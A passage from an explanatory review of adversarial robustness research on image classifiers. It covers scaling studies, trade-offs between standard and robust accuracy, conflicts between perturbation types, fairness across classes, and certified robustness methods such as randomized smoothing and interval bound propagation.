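Training on generated images improved the trade-off on CIFAR-10. The networks from 2020, 2021 and 2023 in the table have the same shape, and both standard and robust accuracy rose as developers added first one million and then 50 million images. The training recipes also changed, so the images may not account for all of the improvement. But progress without extra data was much slower. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the highest robust accuracy achieved without extra data rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 61.10%, through better training, image augmentation and architecture. The difference supports the view of Schmidt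 and colleagues that robustness needs more examples than accuracy does.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each update requires a search for harmful changes to the images. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by training first on small versions of the images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each image with its caption, even when the image had been attacked.

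They then varied the size of the network, the set of images and the length of training. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under a 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Network | Training images | Images processed in the first stage | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L (larger) | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
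| ViT-L | About 13 million more | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | About 13 million more | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H (larger still) | About 1.3 billion more | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Each of the first three steps changes one thing and improves both measures by one to about two points. The total number of images processed includes repeats, so the third row shows that more varied images help even without longer training. The factors also interact. When Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H on ImageNet-1K alone, its robust accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L's, but with the larger image set the difference was 2.2 points. They saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

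### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by how closely their statistics matched those of real photographs. With a perfect match, their formula for the loss on attacked test images is

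L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the experiments determine the other values. (This β is an exponent, not the weight in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images.

The fit put the floor, E, at 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the best generators, so better images lower it. The fit also implied that developers should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computing power, they should use roughly 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images.

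This advice worked when Bartoldson and colleagues tested it. According to the fit, the network that set the 2023 record had too many parameters, 267 million, for its computing budget. With the same budget, they trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59% and barely changed standard accuracy, from 93.25% to 93.11%. They then trained the larger network that holds the record for robust accuracy, 73.71%.

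The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record holder took a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. That makes the ceiling much less certain than the short-range predictions, which are well supported. A new training method or architecture could also follow a different curve.

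### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that attacks had made some images impossible to classify correctly. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then classified these images. Average human accuracy on the full attacked set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly.

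An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classifying it gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one image labeled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them. Other invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

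This finding weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument, which assumes that changes within the usual budgets don't alter how people label photographs. Some changes within the 8/255 budget do alter those labels. A network that kept the original label for such an image would score well on the benchmark even though people would label the image differently.

The agreement between the human result and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample was only three people, all from the research team, who got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images right. Their accuracy on the unaltered versions was about a quarter higher, so they apparently misclassified more than a tenth of those too. Some CIFAR-10 images are so small and blurry that people can't identify them even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that the attacks targeted their network, so the 90% doesn't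 measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool humans.

Even if a network reached human accuracy on attacked images, it could still classify other images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each network matched people's choices on about half of the images made with it. This was expected on average, because exactly one of the two networks matches each choice. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a better test. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

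### Attempts to recover standard accuracy

Progress on RobustBench, the main leaderboard, has slowed since 2024. Bunzel reported in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024, and no entry's best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 exceeds 73.71%. Some researchers have focused on recovering the standard accuracy that adversarial training loses.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question whether attacks succeed because the network's output is too unstable near the image. They measured how much perturbing an image changed the network's scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. After ordinary training, random noise changed the scores more for images on which the network failed, but after adversarial training, attacks changed the scores less for images on which they succeeded. Wang and Liu conclude that the decision boundary is in the wrong place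 for these images, and that forcing the scores to stay constant removes information that training could use to move it. Their method adds a term to the loss that encourages the scores to change steadily, so that halfway between the original image and the attacked one, they have moved about halfway.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised standard accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Using weaker attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness. A plausible reason is that images so close to the decision boundary are unlikely to become robust to the full budget, so training on full-strength attacks only distorts the boundary. Their method uses weaker attacks on these images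 and adds a consistency term. This term trains the network so that its output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image matches its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportion.

Both papers report higher standard and robust accuracy than four common methods and a dozen or more recent ones. TRADES is among the usual baselines. If these results hold, the new methods improve the best available trade-off between the two accuracies for a given network and dataset. However, the largest networks they used were WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-28-10, and researchers in this area usually exclude extra training data to keep comparisons fair. The gains could be smaller for a network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, which might already provide much of the same benefit.

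### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach is to average the outputs of two networks, one robust and one accurate. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the accurate one 0.4. On an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust network might give "dog" a probability of 0.55 and "cat" 0.45, while the accurate network gives "cat" 0.99. The weighted average for "cat" is 0.67, so the combined prediction is correct.

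Suppose an attack makes the accurate network give "dog" a probability of 1 for a picture of a cat, but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05. The weighted averages are 0.54 for "cat" and 0.43 for "dog", so the mixture is still right. With these weights, the accurate network can't change the robust network's answer if the gap between the robust network's top two probabilities is more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. When the gap is smaller, a successful attack on the accurate network can make the mixture wrong even though the robust network alone would be right.

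MixedNUTS (2024) combines an ordinary ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and needs no additional training. It first transforms the robust network's outputs so that confident answers count for more. RobustBench lists it with a standard accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. The robust network appears to be the 2023 record holder, which has 93.25% and 70.69% on its own. If so, mixing raised standard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point. A related entry uses a third network to set the weights for each input and reaches 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy.

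MixedNUTS trades some robustness for accuracy compared with its robust component, as changing β would. But it moves the leaderboard's frontier, because no single network listed there has both such high standard accuracy and a robust accuracy close to that of MixedNUTS. Of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries, only the 2024 record holder and the two mixtures are on the frontier. Every other entry is worse than one of these three on both measures.

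MixedNUTS makes fewer errors than the record holder as long as fewer than about 27% of inputs contain worst-case perturbations. It is therefore probably a better choice than the record holder for a camera exposed only to natural disturbances, although the best ordinary network would make about a tenth as many errors as MixedNUTS on unaltered images.

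## Models made robust to one change that fail on another

Robust accuracy measures performance under one kind of change, averaged over all classes. A network that scores well can still be fragile to other changes and much worse on some classes than on others.

### Two budgets that exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, reused the dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones, and added a second kind of budget. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 reverses the weak features, as before. The new budget limits the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spread over 10,000 weak features, it changes each by only 0.0002.

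| Classifier | Accuracy after shifting the weak features | Accuracy after flipping the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 5% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.87% |

Each row adds up to 100%, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that this holds for every classifier. If the adversary flips the strong feature of a positive input or shifts the weak features of a negative one, the strong feature usually points to the negative class and the weak ones to the positive class, with exactly the same probabilities in both cases. The classifier therefore can't distinguish the two inputs, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two budgets.

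On photographs the conflict is milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. An image counts in the last column only if neither type of attack succeeds:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack | Under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
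| Against ℓ1 changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against the worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered ℓ∞ robustness by about five percentage points and ℓ1 robustness by about four, compared with training against each alone. Training against ℓ∞ changes alone gave almost no protection against rotation. Under the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels, that network classified about 9% of images correctly, compared with 5.9% after ordinary training. Another network, trained against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations, classified 65.7% correctly when the attacker had to choose one type, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

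The results on MNIST were worse. Three networks, each trained against one type of attack, resisted ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of images respectively, but the best network trained against all three types resisted all of them on only 52.4%. The network trained against ℓ∞ changes had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 changes found by projected gradient descent, but only 14.0% under an attack that doesn't use the slope of the loss. Its first layer had learned to disregard pixel values below about 0.3. Since most MNIST pixels are black, the loss was flat around the images and projected gradient descent had no slope to follow, much as with MeanSparse.

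Newer work still finds such conflicts. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes training a network briefly against each of 21 attacks in turn and measuring the effect on its resistance to all of them. Training against ℓp attacks helped with most semantic attacks, which alter properties of the whole image, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. Overall, the losses slightly exceeded the gains. *S2O* (2026), however, reports higher accuracy than any earlier method under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together on CIFAR-10, for one small network design.

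*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives more favourable results. It takes 40 networks already trained on large datasets and adapts them to six small ones, training them against ℓ∞ changes only. On two of the six, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best network got more than 80% right on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and under common disturbances such as blur and snow. Networks that did well on one type of change mostly did well on the others, with an average correlation of about 0.8. That correlation is weaker evidence than the 80% results, because the average ignores whether each correlation was positive or negative, and because some networks are better at everything. Still, the 80% results show that a network trained against one type of change can resist others when the task is easy enough and the starting network is good enough.

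### Keeping the answer when the picture has changed

All these attacks are meant to change a network's answer while the right answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) instead changed handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, and checked whether the networks' answers changed too.

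For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program looked for the most similar training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

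| ℓ∞ budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On images that the program had changed by up to 0.3 and people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 never agreed with them. Larger training budgets increased the disagreement, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

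A larger ε can make a model less correct. Suppose a picture of a 3 becomes a 5 after a change of size 0.35, but remains a 3 after a change of size 0.4 that adds a grey smudge in a corner. If ε is 0.3, the robustness requirement doesn't cover the smudged picture, so the network may misread it. If ε is 0.4, the requirement covers both pictures, so the network must call the 5 a 3. The benchmark counts this as a success because it keeps the original label. Measured robust accuracy can therefore rise while the network becomes wrong about more pictures. No choice of ε suits both changes, because the norm doesn't track which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

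The clearest case is a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of 50 images edited by hand within that limit. People had given 88% of those images a new label, so a network that never changed its answer would score about 12%. The proof was sound, but the errors came from the property it guaranteed, which was that changes within the limit would not alter the network's answer.

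This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that MNIST images of different digits were always more than 0.7 apart, because they measured only images in the dataset, which are centred, cleaned up and nearly black and white. Somebody can draw a readable 5 in shades of grey that is much closer to a 3 than any 5 in the dataset is. The test set contains no such pictures, so standard accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The dataset also lets networks rely on cues that are robust but wrong. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives a change of 0.4, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

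Budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are about ten times the usual budget for colour photographs, so the MNIST figures don't carry over directly. In the trial reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people readily noticed tampering at 8/255, which is a much weaker effect than changing an image's label. But Bartoldson and colleagues did find some CIFAR-10 images that no longer matched their original label at 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues show that the ℓ2 norm can be a very poor measure of visible change in larger pictures. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, while random noise with the same ℓ2 norm was invisible.

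Robust training can also make a network's internal description of an image less prone to this fault. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same internal description in a robust network. Other researchers had found such pairs for ordinary networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also supports this claim. It uses a method that searches for very different images that produce the same response in a network. The images found for a robust ResNet-50 were on average easier to interpret than those for an ordinary one, though this was measured using other networks.

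### Noise improves and fog gets worse

Training against attacks also changes how well a network copes with natural disturbances. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity. The last column is for AutoAugment, which trains the network on a varied mix of transformed images. The researchers left out its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair.

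| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 disturbances | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

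Adversarial training improved accuracy on eight disturbances and reduced it on seven. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but whether the network improved overall depends on how the results are averaged. In fog, the error rate nearly tripled, from 10% to 27%. By a standard measure that averages such ratios, the adversarially trained network did 8% worse than the ordinary one.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail from one pixel to the next. Ordinary networks use both. On ImageNet, a network could classify more than half the images correctly from high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. Adversarial training makes the network ignore much of this detail, so noise and most kinds of blur do less harm. The network then depends more on low frequencies,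 which fog and low contrast disturb. When the researchers added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

The explanation works less well for low-frequency disturbances. Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog reduced accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, whereas it should have helped if a network only needed exposure to such disturbances. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies carry so much of a natural image that a network can't easily learn to ignore them.

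AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on every disturbance except coarse pixels, without losing standard accuracy. Adversarial training is therefore a poor first choice for a system that faces weather and sensor noise but no attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) supports this with a method that learns to imitate natural variation, such as weather, and trains the classifier on the imitations it handles worst. On a dataset of traffic signs, its classifiers were up to 15 points more accurate in difficult weather than the alternatives, including adversarially robust ones. Adversarial training can still be better than no special training, as Mouton and colleagues found for corrupted medical images.

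### Leaning on the background

Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on the background of a picture. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design. In one test, they pasted objects onto backgrounds from pictures of either the same class or a random class, and measured reliance on the background by how much accuracy dropped with the random-class backgrounds. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with ℓ2 changes and five of the ten trained with ℓ∞ changes. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a relative drop of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

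A linear model shows why training against an ℓ2 adversary makes a network rely more on the background. If the output depends only on the object, with a weight of 1, an attacker with budget ε can move the output by ε. If the background usually matches the object, the model can instead give each a weight of 0.5 and produce much the same output on ordinary pictures. The attacker must then divide the budget between two features and can move the output by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by ε at once, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the background feature varies over a wider range than the object feature.

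This protection disappears when the background no longer matches the object. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, the robust networks lost more accuracy than their lower standard accuracy would explain. With noise, blur and similar disturbances, which affect object and background alike, they lost only about as much as expected. The 20 networks were all ResNets of moderate size, and Moayeri and colleagues found the effect much less consistently for ℓ∞ training, the kind most developers use. A system that has to work in places missing from its training data should be tested separately for background reliance, since neither standard nor robust accuracy measures it.

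### Cats lose more than cars

An average over classes can hide a class that loses far more than the rest. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class, and reported the errors class by class (with a budget of 8/255):

| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
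|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, the robust error was 100% for every class. Adversarial training cut it by 66 points for cars and 17 points for cats, but lowered standard accuracy by 4 points for cars and 23.5 points for cats. It therefore reduces overall error only if more than about 6% of car inputs, or 58% of cat inputs, have a worst-case change. However, standard error rose by about the same proportion for both classes, to a little over three times its former level. Much of the gap in standard error thus comes from cats having been harder to recognise under ordinary training.

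Xu and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can harm a difficult class directly. Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes. In the easy class it averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and in the hard class it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The adversary can move it by 1. Choosing the threshold that gives the lowest standard error or the lowest robust error leads to these results:

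| Threshold chosen for | Standard error: easy / hard / average | Robust error: easy / hard / average |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest standard error | 4.9% / 12.1% / 8.5% | 25.5% / 25.1% / 25.3% |
| Lowest robust error | 1.3% / 18.9% / 10.1% | 10.8% / 35.2% / 23.0% |

The robust threshold lowers the average robust error, but only the easy class benefits. The hard class gets worse on both measures.

This matters most if mistakes on the hard class are dangerous. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but fails on a few signs. Failures on rare classes are even easier to overlook. If one picture in a hundred shows a pedestrian, and the error rate for pedestrians rises as much as it did for cats, the overall error rate rises by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

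Developers can reduce the gap between classes if they measure it. Xu and colleagues checked each class during training, gave more weight to the standard errors of classes that had fallen behind, and trained those classes with a larger perturbation budget. The worst class's standard error fell from 33.8% to 26.8% and its robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average standard error rose by 1.5 points. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), a later method that adapts the training settings to each class improved the worst class's robustness without reducing average performance.

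*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) audited 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from 2019 to 2021. The networks' training methods differed widely, but the least robust class was cats in 13 of them and dogs in the other four, which suggests that the weakness comes mainly from the pictures. Shah and colleagues scored each class by the average size of change that the network provably withstands. They conclude that more robust networks tend to treat classes less equally, though their figures show that a wider gap need not leave any class less robust. In a network from 2019, the scores ranged from 0.02 for dogs to 0.26 for trucks. In the newer network with the highest robust accuracy, they ranged from 0.28 for cats to 0.62 for cars, so its weakest class was more robust than the older network's strongest.

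## Proving robustness: what a mathematical guarantee costs in accuracy

A robustness certificate covers every change to the input within the budget, including changes that no attack has tried. Randomized smoothing produces certificates from a vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of the input, while bound-based methods calculate how far the network's output can move. Both usually reduce standard accuracy.

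### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy, and outputs the most common class. A small change to the image hardly affects the vote because the noise is much larger than the change.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove how small the change has to be. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same output for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

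R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and f returns "pig" for 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies. The true probability could be slightly lower than 90.3%, so the method uses a cautious estimate, here 90%, and assumes that the other 10% all goes to one rival class. The radius is then

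R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case. Among all classifiers that return "pig" for 90% of the copies, the share of votes for "pig" falls fastest for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the change. After a change of length r, that classifier's share is Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64. Any other such classifier keeps at least as large a share, so "pig" keeps its majority for any change shorter than 0.64.

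### More noise gives larger radii and more errors

Because the formula uses only the votes, it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet photographs and certified 500 test images at each noise level:

| Noise σ | Standard accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 | Certified, radius 2.0 | Certified, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
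| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides details that f needs. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 makes it possible to certify 12% of images at radius 3.0, but lowers standard accuracy by 23 points. The zeros occur because the number of copies that vote limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate of pA is only 99.993%, which caps the radius at 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

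These radii are small compared with attacks that change every pixel. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an ℓ2 change of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that the basic method cannot close this gap. The largest ℓ∞ radius it can certify while keeping standard accuracy high shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values.

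A smoothed classifier can also be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input value and noise of σ = 1. The base classifier f returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. The smoothed classifier returns "yes" for every input, so no change to the input can alter its output. But at zero only 54% of the votes are for "yes", so the certificate covers changes of only 0.1. Mohapatra and colleagues enlarge the certified region by also measuring how quickly the vote changes near the input. This helped considerably for the ℓ1 norm but only a little for ℓ2.

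Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, meaning the sampling has at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a radius that is too large. Classifying the 100,000 copies used for each certificate took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier got 65% right and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1% but took 15 seconds. An attacker can make the system abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

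The computation needed for certification has since fallen. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates for CIFAR-10 images computed on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. On ImageNet, the highest certified accuracies still come from methods that include a diffusion model, a type of image generator. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these methods are 9 to 12 times slower than its own, which is less accurate.

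### Passing an interval through two neurons

Bound-based methods calculate with ranges of inputs. The simplest, interval bound propagation (IBP), finds a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer with weights W. If each input can move by up to ε from its value in x₀, each neuron's interval is centred on its entry in Wx₀ and extends on either side by ε times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights.

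Take two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and let an attacker change each by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the network's score is a − b − 0.3, where a positive score means the right class. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. So a lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and b between 0 and 0.4.
3. The score is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 1.0 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

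The interval includes negative scores, so IBP cannot certify robustness, even though a − b equals 2x₂ for these inputs and the true range is 0.1 to 0.5. The interval is twice as wide because it combines the lowest a, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest b, which requires x₁ = 0.6. Errors like this compound with depth. If every layer of a seven-layer network doubled the width, the final interval would be 128 times as wide as the true range.

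### Complete and incomplete verification

IBP is an incomplete verifier, so a network may be robust even when IBP fails to prove it. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that no harmful change exists or finds one.

Most networks in this research use neurons like a and b, called ReLUs, which output zero when their sum is negative. A complete verifier can treat "sum positive" and "sum negative" as separate cases for each neuron. Within each combination of cases the network is linear, so the lowest score is easy to find exactly. In the example, neither sum can become negative, so there is only one combination, and the verifier proves that the score is at least 0.1. With 20 neurons whose sums could have either sign, there may be a million combinations, and with 300 there may be more than 10⁹⁰.

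Modern verifiers combine the two approaches. They use quick bounds to dismiss cases that are clearly safe and split only the rest. The worst-case time still grows exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set a time limit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows 600 seconds per image, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could take 69 days. A complete verifier that runs out of time neither proves nor disproves robustness, which can also happen with an incomplete one.

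A verifier can certify almost no images when the network has had only adversarial training. De Palma tested such a network with perturbations of up to 2/255. It had 88.2% standard accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes proofs easier by building the bounds into the loss. Adversarial training uses the worst change an attack can find, which may understate the true worst loss. IBP training instead overstates the true worst loss, because it uses the worst score in the final interval. In the two-neuron example, IBP training would adjust the weights to raise the worst score, which is −0.1.

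It could do this by removing the cancellation. The input x₁ raises the score through a and lowers it by the same amount through b, so it has no net effect, but both effects widen the interval. If a single neuron computed 2x₂, the interval would be exact. Training for tight bounds therefore discourages weights that offset each other. Networks need such weights to make comparisons, such as detecting an edge by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) describes the result as a strong constraint on the parameters, and notes that IBP training also switches many neurons off.

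Training with a tighter bound usually produces worse networks. The loss jumps when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard to reduce step by step. Researchers have instead kept the loose intervals but relied on them less.

SABR, the method of *Certified Training* (2022), first runs an attack to find a nearly worst-case input and then passes only a small box around that input through the network. In the example, the attack would find x₂ = 0.2. A box of radius 0.04 that just fits inside the budget there gives scores from 0.02 to 0.34, with the lower end much closer to the true minimum of 0.1. Because the small box leaves out most of the budget, the training loss provides no guarantee. The guarantee has to come from a verifier, which checks the finished network over the full budget.

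A later method, MTL-IBP, averages the adversarial loss and the IBP loss with adjustable weights. Two methods from 2026 also train the new network to imitate a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to copy the teacher's internal description of the image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's output probabilities instead.

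### Standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Published comparisons had often used different verifiers and poorly tuned baselines, so Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network and tuned them carefully. The first four rows below are their results. CC-Dist's figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, and the last two rows come from Melis and colleagues. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. With ordinary training, the seven-layer network reaches a standard accuracy of 91.3%.

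| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.7% / about 0% | 78.7% / about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| SortNet (a different architecture) | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |

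At the smaller budget, the newer methods are better than IBP on both measures. At 8/255, they have recovered some standard accuracy, but certified accuracy has barely changed. AD-CERT's 0.8-point lead over CC-Dist at 8/255 may be chance, since De Palma's individual runs varied by about half a point. Tuning also explains some of the progress reported earlier. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the best recent method appeared to leave 8% fewer images uncertified than IBP, but after Mao and colleagues tuned both, the difference was 2.5%.

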